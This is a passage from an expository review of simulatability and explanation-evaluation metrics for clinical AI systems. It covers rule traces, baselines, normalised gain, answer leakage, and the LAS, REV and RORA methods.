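In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to supply the missing reasons automatically. He worked with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to the poisonous one. The program lowered the dose for patients likely to be sensitive to the drug. For instance, if blood calcium was above 10, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. For patients with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the factor was 0.67.

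The program generated its explanations by translating its own code and the trace. Swartout saw this as an advantage because the explanations had to match what the program did. If programmers instead wrote the explanations in advance, they could later change the code and forget to update the text, which would then describe an older version of the program.

The translated trace could not explain why the dose was lowered. Medical students and fellows who tried the program for Swartout in 1979 named this as one of the main things they wanted to know. The calcium rule exists because high calcium makes parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to start setting the rhythm. Digitalis has the same effect, and the two together can cause a life-threatening disturbance. Swartout compared the program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder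 is for. The cake still turns out fine, and an onlooker with the recipe can predict every step.

His solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the digitalis advisor. XPLAIN started from a model of causes and effects in the heart and a set of general principles. One principle was to reduce the dose if the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. XPLAIN searched the model for such conditions, found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a step for each, and recorded how it had derived them. When a doctor asked why the advisor had asked for the potassium level, the answer included the causal chain as well as the effect on the dose.

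For a patient with low potassium, a reader could predict the lower dose from either a bare trace or XPLAIN's fuller answer. Both would get the same predictability score, although only XPLAIN's answer includes a medical reason.

### Wrong rules predict just as well

XPLAIN's reasons are only as good as the model they come from, and a bare trace has even less protection against mistakes. Suppose someone entering rule 2 of the toy system types 80 instead of 8. A 45-year-old with Lyme disease now can't have doxycycline. The trace shows that the patient is under 80 and that the system removed doxycycline and left amoxicillin, so every careful observer predicts the decision even though the rule is wrong. The trace is still useful because it makes the mistake easy to find.

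A rule can also be too simple without being outright wrong. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, illustrates symbolic reasoning with three rules about a patient with high pressure inside the skull, blurred vision and nausea. The rules are that these symptoms indicate a serious problem in the head, that a clear scan rules out bleeding, and that high pressure without bleeding suggests a stroke caused by a blocked vessel. Anyone can derive the stroke from these rules in a few seconds. A neurologist would also consider idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises without a known cause and the scan often looks normal. This diagnosis can't appear in the trace because none of the rules include it.

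An experiment with real patient records shows how this can affect advice. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, built an explanation engine for a system that covers dengue, malaria and influenza. The system compares patients with a *knowledge graph*, a network of links between diseases and findings. The engine turns the results into rule traces and can recommend only actions from a fixed policy that clinicians have reviewed.

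Das and colleagues checked 30 patients against each of the three diseases, which produced 90 traces. The engine normally separates findings that the system has only partly encoded from findings that nobody measured. They deliberately removed this distinction from the input, so the altered version treated both as missing. The rules and the diagnostic scores stayed the same.

The recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 traces. In ten dengue traces, the engine no longer counted haemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that serves as a warning sign, as observed by doctors, and it recommended rest and fluids by mouth instead of an urgent review. The other ten traces gained an extra test. The researchers reran the rules on the altered inputs and reproduced all 40 added or removed actions. An observer with the same rules and inputs could have predicted the loss of the urgent review as reliably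 as the original advice. Das and colleagues say that traceability lets people inspect the rules but does not validate them clinically.

### When a language model supplies the premises

Many newer systems combine the two approaches. A language model reads the case and writes down facts or arguments, and a symbolic engine uses them to decide:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\text{language model}}\; \hat{F} \;\xrightarrow{\text{engine with rules } K}\; d$$

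The hat on $\hat{F}$ marks these as the facts the model reports. Only the second arrow carries a guarantee. If a language model supplies the toy system's facts and overlooks the "no" in "no sign of Lyme disease", the engine will recommend amoxicillin for a child who doesn't have the disease. Every line of the trace will still be valid, because the mistake happened before the trace began.

In ArgMed-Agents, the language model supplies the attacks between arguments as well as the arguments themselves, which is closer to supplying both the rules and the facts. The guarantee covers only the step from the finished graph to the set of acceptable arguments. Hong and colleagues treat everything the model generates as an assumption that may be wrong.

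They also conjecture that the clinical reasoning contains errors if and only if the solver accepts no treatment. This implies that the reasoning is free of errors whenever the solver accepts a treatment, which can't be true in general. If the language model generates a false claim about a drug and no counterargument to it, nothing in the graph attacks the claim, and the solver has to accept it.

The guarantee also does not always extend to reaching a single decision. In the first version of the paper, the migraine case ends in a tie between propranolol and verapamil.

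The order can also be reversed, with the engine making the decision and a language model putting the explanation into readable prose. Das and colleagues plan to add this, with the model restricted to statements that the rules support, but they have not tested whether the restriction works. The decision would still follow from the trace, but a doctor who saw only the prose would again be relying on a generated record. This is a modern form of the problem Swartout saw in explanations that programmers write separately from the code.

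For a hybrid system, it would make sense to measure predictability separately for the symbolic and generated parts of the record. Hong and colleagues' observer read both together, so it is unclear how much of the 0.91 came from the symbolic part, which is the part with the guarantee.

### Why 0.95 and not 1?

If a trace and its rules entail the decision, an ideal observer should always predict it correctly. Das and colleagues in effect acted as such an observer when they re-ran the rules, and their results matched the engine's recommendations in all 90 traces. Hong and colleagues' observer predicted five of 100 decisions wrongly. They did not publish those five cases, so the reasons for the errors can only be inferred.

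The simplest possibility is that the observer made mistakes. It was a language model, and Hong and colleagues cite research showing that such models handle single steps of logic well but get much worse as the number of steps grows. For that reason, Hong and colleagues gave the logic in ArgMed-Agents to a solver. The observer had no solver to help it follow the clinical system's traces.

Medical knowledge could also have misled the observer. If the six-year-old with Lyme disease were allergic to penicillin, the toy system would still recommend amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin, because it has no rule about allergies. An observer who knows some medicine may not believe this and predict something else. That prediction would lose a point, even though the observer had noticed a dangerous gap in the rules.

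The trace may also have left out something that affected the decision. MYCIN's rules identified the likely bacteria, but in the early versions ordinary program code chose the drugs. Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that this code's logic had become too confusing to explain easily, and he and his colleagues started again. Someone who had only the rule trace from an early version would have had to work out the prescription themselves. Das and colleagues designed their engine for auditing, but even there some steps list at most eight findings, and one leaves out a numerical condition that it tested.

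Even when each rule is complete, the rules may not settle what happens when several apply. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* gives the example of a digitalis patient who has high calcium and low potassium. Each finding calls for a lower dose, but the two rules don't determine whether to lower it once or twice. It should be lowered twice, and an observer would also need to see that instruction to predict the dose.

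Even a few ties would have a similar effect. If the clinical system had ended with two equally good options in ten of the 100 cases and picked one by a method the trace did not show, an observer who predicted the other 90 perfectly and guessed on those ten would score 0.95 on average. There is no evidence that this happened.

This observer scored about 0.95 on records that should have come close to determining the decision, so the score is a useful reference point for readability. If the observer scores about as high on a language model's records under the same conditions, it can tell what the model decided about as easily as it can from a rule trace. A language model could beat 0.95 just by stating its choice more plainly, so the score is not an upper limit on the quality of explanations. If Hong's team added XPLAIN's kind of medical reasons to their clinical system's traces, doctors would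 have better explanations, but the score might stay the same, or even fall if the longer text confused the observer.

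## How often would an observer be right without the record?

A doctor who hasn't read any of InstructGPT's reasoning can predict one of its three decisions about the woman who wants to stop smoking, because the correct answer is varenicline and the model chose it under one of the three instructions. The prediction earns a point even though the doctor didn't use the record.

The more accurate a system is, the more of its decisions an observer can predict from the questions alone. If a system never made a mistake, an observer who knew enough medicine could predict all its decisions even if its records were blank. Comparing two systems' predictability scores therefore partly compares their accuracy, even though the formula for the score doesn't include the correct answer.

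González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, measured this effect in people. They showed online workers a question and a Wikipedia passage and asked which words a language model would pick as the answer. One model was good at the task. The researchers trained another to ignore meaning and pick the first place where the question's last word appeared in the passage. Without explanations, the workers correctly predicted the good model's answer on 45% of questions and the bad model's on 16%. Their predictions were the correct answer to the question about equally often, 46% of the time for the good model and 48% for the bad one. The workers seem to have answered the question themselves in both cases, and only the good model's answers tended to match theirs. They didn't work out the bad model's simple rule, even though they saw its real answer after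 every question.

### Agreement by chance

The size of the effect on four-option exam questions is easy to estimate. Suppose the system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and the observer, working without the record, would answer a share *b* correctly. If both are right, they have picked the same option. When their successes are independent, this happens with probability *ab*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). There are three wrong options, so if mistakes fall evenly on them, the two pick the same one a third of the time. The *baseline*, which is the observer's score on the same cases without the record, is then

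$$m = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3}$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this formula to calculate how often two language models would agree if they were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree by chance on at least 81% of questions, and two that are each 50% accurate would agree on at least 25%.

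Rearranging the formula shows how much the system's accuracy matters:

$$m = \frac{1-b}{3} + \frac{4b-1}{3}\,a$$

If the observer guesses at random, *b* is 0.25, the second term is zero, and the baseline is 0.25 for every system. If the observer knows all the answers, the baseline equals the system's accuracy. When *b* is 0.85, the baseline rises by eight points for every ten-point increase in the system's accuracy.

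Hong and colleagues did not report their observer's own accuracy on MedQA questions. A reasonable guess is 0.85, since the fourteen current models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested averaged 82.3% on multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4's accuracy was 67.8% when it answered directly, 71.4% with chain of thought and 83.3% with ArgMed-Agents. For these three accuracies, the formula gives baselines of 0.59, 0.62 and 0.72 respectively.

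### Gain and normalised gain

The obvious correction is to subtract the baseline. If *s* is the predictability score with the record, the *gain* is

$$\text{gain} = s - m$$

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this correction to written explanations in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They argued that an observer's success does not reflect the quality of an explanation if the observer could have guessed the output from the input alone. They subtract case by case, so each case contributes 1 if the explanation turned a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, the question is when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". A person explained this answer with the words "being able to use", which was another of the options. The observer guessed correctly without the explanation and wrongly with it, so that case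 contributes −1. A small average gain can therefore mean that the explanations rarely made a difference, or that they helped and misled about equally often.

Gains are hard to compare when baselines differ, because an observer who starts at 0.80 can improve by at most 0.20. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved the weakest of five observers from 65.0% to 76.9%, but the strongest only from 79.4% to 84.2%. To allow for this, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

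$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{s - m}{1 - m}$$

The normalised gain is 1 if the record lets the observer predict every decision, 0 if it makes no difference overall and negative if it makes predictions worse. It only partly corrects for differences between observers. The weakest observer's normalised gain is 0.34 and the strongest's is 0.23, so results from different observers still aren't interchangeable.

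The next table applies both measures to the clinical study. The baselines are estimates that assume an observer with 85% accuracy and independent mistakes. Nobody has measured the real baselines, so the last three columns are only illustrative.

| System | Record | Predictability score | Estimated baseline | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
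| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | ArgMed-Agents | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | ArgMed-Agents | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

ArgMed-Agents still leads the other two methods, but an observer could get much of each method's score without the record. With GPT-4, an observer would have correctly predicted about 72 of ArgMed-Agents' 100 decisions that way. ArgMed-Agents beat chain of thought by 0.18, and its higher accuracy would produce about half of that difference even if the observer had no record.

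Normalising the scores almost eliminates GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. With chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 0.73 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.59, but their normalised gains are 0.29 and 0.28. With ArgMed-Agents, GPT-3.5's normalised gain is slightly higher than GPT-4's. If these baselines are roughly right, GPT-4 was easier to predict mainly because it was more often correct.

The assumption about what the observer knows greatly affects the size of the normalised gains, but not the order of the three methods. For GPT-4, the gains would be 0.01, 0.06 and 0.46 if the observer knew every answer, and 0.57, 0.64 and 0.88 if it knew nothing and guessed at random. Direct answers could therefore have explained almost nothing or more than half of what there was to explain.

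The clinical decision support system is missing from the table because its accuracy is unknown. Its normalised gain would be 0.89 if it answered 60% of the questions correctly, 0.74 at 95%, and 0.67 at 100%. The last figure is slightly below the one for ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4. The difference in what the records contributed could therefore be large or zero, and comparing 0.95 with 0.91 doesn't show which.

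### The direct answers

The scores for direct answers nearly match the models' accuracy. This is consistent with an observer that always picks the correct option, because the formula reduces to *m* = *a* when *b* is 1.

That does not prove the observer behaved this way. An observer with 85% accuracy that learned a little from the records could reach the same scores, as the table shows.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, the observer predicted 59% of GPT-3.5's decisions although the model was right only 48% of the time, so the observer probably predicted some of the model's mistakes rather than always choosing the correct answer. It may have used the record when the reasoning pointed to an answer and relied on its own medical knowledge when there was little reasoning. It would have relied on its own knowledge most often for direct answers, which came without step-by-step reasoning.

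### When the observer makes the same mistakes

The estimated baselines are probably too low, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if their mistakes were random and independent.

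Shared mistakes can raise the baseline in two ways. If *w* is the share of questions that both the system and the observer get wrong, and *c* is how often they then pick the same option, the baseline is

$$m = a + b - 1 + (1 + c)\,w$$

The first formula is the special case where *w* is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) and *c* is 1/3. Raising *c* to 0.6 adds less than one percentage point to the baseline for ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4, because independent answerers would both be wrong on only 2.5% of the questions. Difficult questions matter more, because both the system and the observer tend to get them wrong, which increases *w*. If half of the observer's mistakes fall on questions that the system also gets wrong, the baseline for ArgMed-Agents rises from 0.72 to 0.80, and the three normalised gains for GPT-4 fall to 0.09, 0.15 and 0.54.

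The overlap in mistakes depends on which models the experimenter pairs. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company and between models that were individually more accurate, even if different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In the extreme case, an observer that is an identical copy of the system, with no randomness in its answers, can predict every decision by answering the question itself. Hong and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned as their observer, so readers cannot tell how closely it was related to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

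### Measuring the baseline

An experimenter can avoid this guesswork by giving the same observer the same questions without the records. If the observer is a language model, this *no-record condition* requires little more than a second set of predictions. But a model trained only with records may predict badly without them because the input is unfamiliar, which would make the records seem more helpful than they are. Hase, Zhang and colleagues addressed this by randomly leaving out either the question or the explanation while training their observer.

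The comparison is harder with people, because someone who has just read the record can't then predict as if they hadn't. Hase and Bansal measured the baseline first and showed the explanations afterwards, which risks confusing the effect of the explanations with the effect of practice. González and colleagues used different people for each condition. This avoids the problem but takes more participants, and differences between the groups add noise.

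The experimenter also has to decide what else the observer may know. In their new-case tests, Mayne and colleagues normally show the observer the model's first answer in both conditions, so that only the explanation differs. When they removed that answer from the baseline, the smallest of the six models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family showed the largest gain, although it had the lowest normalised gain in the main test. That model almost always picks the same option within a dataset, so an observer can learn a lot about its next answer from a single earlier one, and the gain credited to the explanation included information that came from the first answer.

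### Choosing different cases

Another remedy is to include more of the system's mistakes, since an observer who merely answers the question will rarely predict them. If the system is wrong on half of the selected cases, an observer who always answers correctly scores only 0.5. An observer who is 85% accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the system's has a baseline of 0.45, however accurate the system is on ordinary questions.

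An experiment in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) shows why the mistakes are informative. Participants saw 89 images and predicted which of two labels an image-recognition system had given each one. The system was wrong on 59 of them. Without explanations, participants picked the image's correct label 73% of the time, apparently because they expected the system to label the images as they would. Another group also saw maps highlighting the parts of each image that had most influenced the system. The maps made predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate where the system was wrong and about 3 points less accurate where it was right.

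The maps improved predictions by about 8 points overall in this experiment, but that figure depends on the share of images the system got right. If the system had been right on 90% of them, and the maps' effects for right and wrong decisions had stayed the same, the maps would have made predictions about one point worse. Over-sampling mistakes makes the effect of an explanation easier to see, but the average no longer describes ordinary use. Reporting the results separately for right and wrong decisions lets readers weight them to suit their own setting.

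Finding enough mistakes can also be difficult. The best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test was right on 94.7% of the licensing-exam questions, so an experimenter would need more than 900 questions to collect 50 mistakes. The experimenter also needs the correct answers, which are easy to get for an exam and much harder to get for real patients. Different systems fail on different questions, so a sample balanced for one system is not balanced for the others. The experimenter may therefore have to give up the question-by-question comparison that makes small differences between systems easier to detect.

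The no-record condition is also necessary when the sample is balanced. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced right and wrong decisions and still found baselines above 0.7 on several datasets. An observer must match at least 40% of the system's mistakes to reach 0.7 on such a sample.

Hase and Bansal used both remedies with students, and the resulting estimates were imprecise. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of one model's decisions about film reviews and 71% of another's about people's incomes. The researchers then collected roughly 200 responses per explanation method for each type of data. The changes in accuracy had margins of error of about 9 to 13 percentage points, and only one of the ten was statistically significant. Detecting a gain of a few points takes far more data than reporting a raw score.

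A third option is to use cases the observer can't easily solve. Poché and colleagues recommend new or difficult tasks because they saw the clearest gains when the observer had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. In the formula, harder cases lower *b*, which weakens the link between the baseline and the system's accuracy.

González and colleagues got a similar effect by using a model whose behaviour nobody would expect, and it changed their conclusion about which explanations were better. They compared two ways of highlighting the words that most influenced the model's answer, plain gradients and a more sophisticated method called integrated gradients. With the good model, people predicted 84% of answers using integrated gradients and 79% using plain gradients. With the bad model, the order reversed, with 58% for integrated gradients and 69% for plain gradients. If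 they had tested only the good model, they would have recommended integrated gradients, which helped less when people's expectations were wrong.

González and colleagues note that some researchers have gone further and tested explanations of systems that recommend medicines to aliens. No reader has prior beliefs about alien medicine. But a record about a real patient relies on what readers already know, such as what a tremor is, so a result from an invented world may not apply to a hospital. Difficult real cases may have records that are also harder to follow, so a low score could mean that the observer did not understand the medicine, even if the explanation would have been clear to a specialist.

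### Baselines close to 1

Normalised gain becomes unreliable when the baseline is very high. Suppose an observer correctly predicts 95 of 100 decisions without the record and 97 with it. The improvement is 2 of a possible 5, so the normalised gain is 0.4. One more correct prediction would raise it to 0.6, and one fewer would lower it to 0.2. If the baseline were 50 and the score with the record were 70, the normalised gain would also be 0.4, but one prediction would change it by only 0.02.

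The reason is the division by 1 − *m*. If the baseline is known exactly, the standard error of the normalised gain is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{normalised gain}) = \frac{\mathrm{SE}(s)}{1-m}$$

and uncertainty about the baseline adds to this. For ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4, a standard error of 0.029 in the score becomes 0.10 in the normalised gain, so even with the estimated baseline taken as exact, the 0.68 in the table has a margin of about 0.2 on either side. Negative values can become extreme. An observer who drops from 95 correct predictions to 85 has a normalised gain of −2. If the baseline is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero.

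Mayne and colleagues warn about this and advise choosing observers and cases carefully. The problem will grow as medical systems improve, since both the system and the observer will nearly always be right on easy exam questions. Reporting the baseline and the score next to the normalised gain lets readers see when a large gain comes from only a few cases.

### Systems that change their answers

Even a perfect observer may be unable to reach a normalised gain of 1, because some systems give different answers when asked the same question again. Imagine a model that recommends propranolol in seven out of ten runs and verapamil in the other three. An observer who knows this can do no better than to predict propranolol every time and be right 70% of the time. If $q_i$ is the probability of the system's most common decision on case *i*, the highest score an observer can expect without knowing how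 a particular run went is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for new-case prediction. They had two models answer each question many times and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, the largest of the six Qwen 3 models, the measured normalised gain was 35.6% and the ceiling was 77.8%. The explanations raised observers' plain score from 71% to 81%, and the ceiling corresponds to a plain score of about 94%. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the normalised gain was 34.9% and the ceiling was 91.0%.

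Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 46% of what was possible and Gemma's 38%, although the two models look equally good on normalised gain alone. Inconsistency accounts for part of the shortfall, especially for Qwen3-32B, but observers would have missed many answers even if both models had been perfectly consistent.

A reliable estimate of this kind requires a fairly large number of repeated runs, because a small number makes the model look more consistent than it is. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true ceiling is 50%. But in three runs, one answer always comes up at least twice, and the more frequent answer makes up 75% of the runs on average.

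In same-case prediction, the record comes from the same run as the decision, which changes what the ceiling applies to. If the model argues for verapamil in the three runs where it chooses verapamil, an observer who reads the records can predict all ten decisions. The limit of 70% then applies only to the baseline, and inconsistency leaves more for the record to contribute. The score with the record is limited by whatever randomness remains after the model has written its reasoning. In the notation used earlier for generated records, this ceiling is

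$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{d}\, p_\theta(d \mid x_i, r_i)$$

An experimenter could estimate the ceiling on an observer's accuracy by keeping each record fixed and having the model complete it with a decision several times. Hong and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so their language models' decisions should have varied little once the record was fixed, and the ceiling was probably close to 1.

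A reader could also learn from an explanation that the decision was close. Mayne and colleagues note that a perfectly faithful model would report this uncertainty in its explanations, but they never saw a model do so.

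## What if the record already states the answer?

In the question about the woman who wants to stop smoking, InstructGPT chose option B, the nicotine patch, under one of its three instructions. Here are two invented records for that decision. One reads, "I have considered all four options carefully, so the answer is B." The other reads, "The lozenges kept her awake. Nicotine replacement could still work in a form that she can take off before bed."

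The sentence about considering all four options gives no reason for the choice and would fit any exam question where the system picked B. The record about the lozenges gives a reason but doesn't name an option, so the observer has to work out which of the four comes off at night. Most observers will manage that and some won't, but all of them can read "B" in the other record. A system that wrote only sentences like the one about considering all four options would have a perfect predictability score.

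*Answer leakage* occurs when a record states or plainly implies the decision, so the observer can predict it without following any reasoning. Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for this. If an observer can predict 60% of the decisions without a record, a sentence that only states the decision raises accuracy to 100%, which gives a gain of 0.40 and a normalised gain of 1.

### Good explanations leak too

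Discarding every record that leaks the answer would also discard most good explanations, because people usually explain a choice by giving reasons for it. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked the answer in about 85% of cases in a collection of common-sense questions, and in about 97% of cases in a collection about whether one sentence follows from another. They did not think leaking made an explanation bad.

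They counted an explanation as leaking if an observer could name the answer from the explanation alone. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a girl running and the second says that a boy runs into a wall. The explanation is "A girl is not a boy." It doesn't contain the word "contradiction", but someone who saw only the explanation would probably guess that the sentences contradict each other.

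This test also counts lucky guesses as leaks. Each question had three possible answers, so an observer who learned nothing from the explanation would still guess right a third of the time. Correcting for this would lower the two estimates to about 78% and 96%, still most of the explanations.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues kept the leaking explanations and analysed them separately. Their observer predicts each decision three times: from the question and the record, from the question alone, and from the record alone. Let $g_i$ be the gain on case *i*, which is 1, 0 or −1, and let $k_i$ be 1 if the record alone was enough and 0 if it was not. With $n_1$ leaking records and $n_0$ others, *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) is

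$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0} g_i\right)$$

A record can help an observer predict the model's decision through its content or by revealing the answer. Following reasoning from causal inference, records that reveal the answer are compared only with each other, as are records that don't, which is supposed to isolate the effect of the content. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the larger one from dominating the result.

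Suppose 80 of 100 records leak and have an average gain of 0.40, and the other 20 have an average gain of 0.05. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33. The adjusted score is (0.40 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.225.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with four ways of training a language model to explain itself. From the explanations for the common-sense questions, the observer correctly predicted 92.3% of the answers of a model trained to answer and then justify its answer, and 90.1% of people's answers. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, each give or take about 4 points. In the best of the four methods, the model wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. Its explanations scored 10.3 on these questions and 6.7 on the sentence pairs, where human explanations scored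 4.3. On both datasets, explanations written to support a given answer scored higher than comparable explanations written without one.

The observer in these tests was a small language model, so three of the researchers did the same task on 600 cases. They agreed with the model about whether an explanation leaked the answer in 78% of cases. Most of the disagreements were leaks that the model had missed. The researchers could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations it had classed as not leaking. They agreed with it less about the gain on individual cases, where the correlation was 0.29. With a different language model as the observer, the score of the human explanations for the sentence pairs fell from 4.3 to −1.1.

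Hase and colleagues also had online workers rate the explanations. The ratings did not correlate with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. A researcher who relied on readers' ratings would therefore tend to favor explanations that leak the answer.

### Does averaging remove the leak?

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, objected that it is unclear how averaging over the two groups solves the problem. In the worked example, the leaking records contribute 0.20 of the 0.225, but 80 records that only stated the answer would produce the same gain of 0.40 if the observer's baseline on those cases were 0.60. The adjustment reduces the weight of the leaking group but doesn't show whether its records contain any reasons.

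The score also becomes unreliable when nearly every record leaks. If all of them do, the non-leaking group is empty and the formula divides by zero. If 99 out of 100 leak, the one remaining record counts for half the score. With a gain of 0.40 in the leaking group, LAS would be 0.70, 0.20 or −0.30, depending on whether the reasoning in that record helped the predictor, made no difference or misled it.

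LAS has a serious problem with rule-based systems, where a careful reader can derive the decision from the trace alone. It checks whether the record alone is enough to predict the decision, so it can't distinguish a trace that proves the decision from one that only says "so the answer is B". It would class every complete trace as leaking, which would leave the score undefined for an ideal clinical decision support system.

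Pruthi and colleagues proposed withholding explanations during the test. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples with explanations, then predicts the teacher's decisions on new examples without them. To check that leakage no longer helped, they made up empty explanations for film reviews, highlighting the first tenth of the words if the teacher had called the review positive and the next tenth if negative. Anyone who saw these highlights during the test could read off every decision. Students trained with them generally did no better than students trained without explanations, and one did much worse, predicting 82.8% of decisions instead of 91.5%. With the best of the genuine explanations, that same student predicted 93.9%.

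This solves the leakage problem by instead measuring how much a reader can learn about a system in general from a collection of explanations. But a doctor with one patient and one recommendation wants to know whether the record explains that recommendation.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, avoid leakage by turning the explanation into a new question for the model. If a model explains its answer about a barking dog by saying that a dog is an animal, they replace "dog" with "animal" and check whether the model's new answer fits the explanation. Their method covers only questions about whether one statement follows from another, where explanations often have a simple logical form.

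### What does the record add to the answer?

Another approach is to measure how much a record adds beyond the answer itself. REV, a method that Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) introduced in *REV*, compares each record with an empty restatement of the question and answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the restatement is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One language model sees only the restatement *b*, and another sees the restatement and the record *r*. The score is the difference between the log probabilities that they give to the answer *d*:

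$$\text{REV} = \log g(d \mid r, b) - \log g'(d \mid b)$$

The restatement has already leaked the answer, so a record that only repeats the answer should score about zero. On common-sense questions, the restatements themselves scored high on LAS and low on REV. Unlike LAS, REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied REV to chains of thought, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had similar average scores (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA only 59%. REV therefore avoids rewarding a system merely for being accurate. However, it doesn't check whether a record's claims are true, and it needs good human explanations to train its two models.

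REV has a further weakness when the restatement makes the answer obvious. If the first model already gives the answer a probability of 0.98, even a perfect record can add no more than −log 0.98, or about 0.02. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out this problem and propose a method that tries to make the evaluating model ignore the leak. It has four steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to guess the answer from the record alone, and find the words it relies on. A model this simple is unlikely to follow an argument, so these words are probably leaks.
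2. Make a version of each record for every possible answer by rewriting only those words. The correct answer stays the same, so the rewritten words no longer indicate it.
3. Train a larger model on all the versions, with a penalty if its predictions don't work equally well on each of them.
4. Compare the log probability that this model gives to the answer with that of a model that sees only the question.

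Jiang and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written records list relevant facts, for instance that horses are bigger than people. They also made three kinds of records that leak the answer. The table shows the average scores. The columns use different scales, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Record | Raw gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
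|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Records that stated only the answer had three times the raw gain of records that gave only the facts, and adding the facts to the answer made no difference. LAS was undefined for two kinds of record because every record of those kinds leaked the answer, a problem Pruthi and colleagues had warned about. Only RORA scored the facts about the same with and without the answer and scored both well above the empty records. RORA also agreed better with human ratings of individual records, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV.

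RORA's scores depend on its settings, and too strong a penalty pushes them all towards zero. Like REV, it doesn't check facts. It also assumes that leaks can be separated from reasons, although Jiang and colleagues concede that the two are usually entangled. In the migraine case, the deciding argument was that propranolol would also help with the tremor. The word "propranolol" reveals the decision, but it is also the subject of the reason.

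REV and RORA are earlier methods, tested with small models and explanations mostly a few sentences long. Little later work seems to build on RORA, and it is unclear how well either method would handle the thousands of words a current reasoning model can write. Several experiments from 2026 take a more direct approach by controlling how much of the record the reader sees.

### Deleting the answer

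The simplest remedy is to delete the line that states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave language models school maths problems with worked solutions and inserted errors into the last third of each solution. When the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", the errors lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When he removed that line beforehand, the same kind of errors lowered it by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, though it could usually answer correctly without it.

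Garcia also gave models solutions with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. Small models are therefore poor judges of whether a record's reasoning supports its conclusion. But in a prediction test, copying the final answer is the best strategy. If a system's reasoning leads to varenicline but it then picks the nicotine patch, an observer who follows the argument will predict the wrong treatment.

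Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can also use the gaps left by deletion to infer what was removed. If a record says that a drug "does [blank] cross the placenta", the missing word is almost certainly "not".

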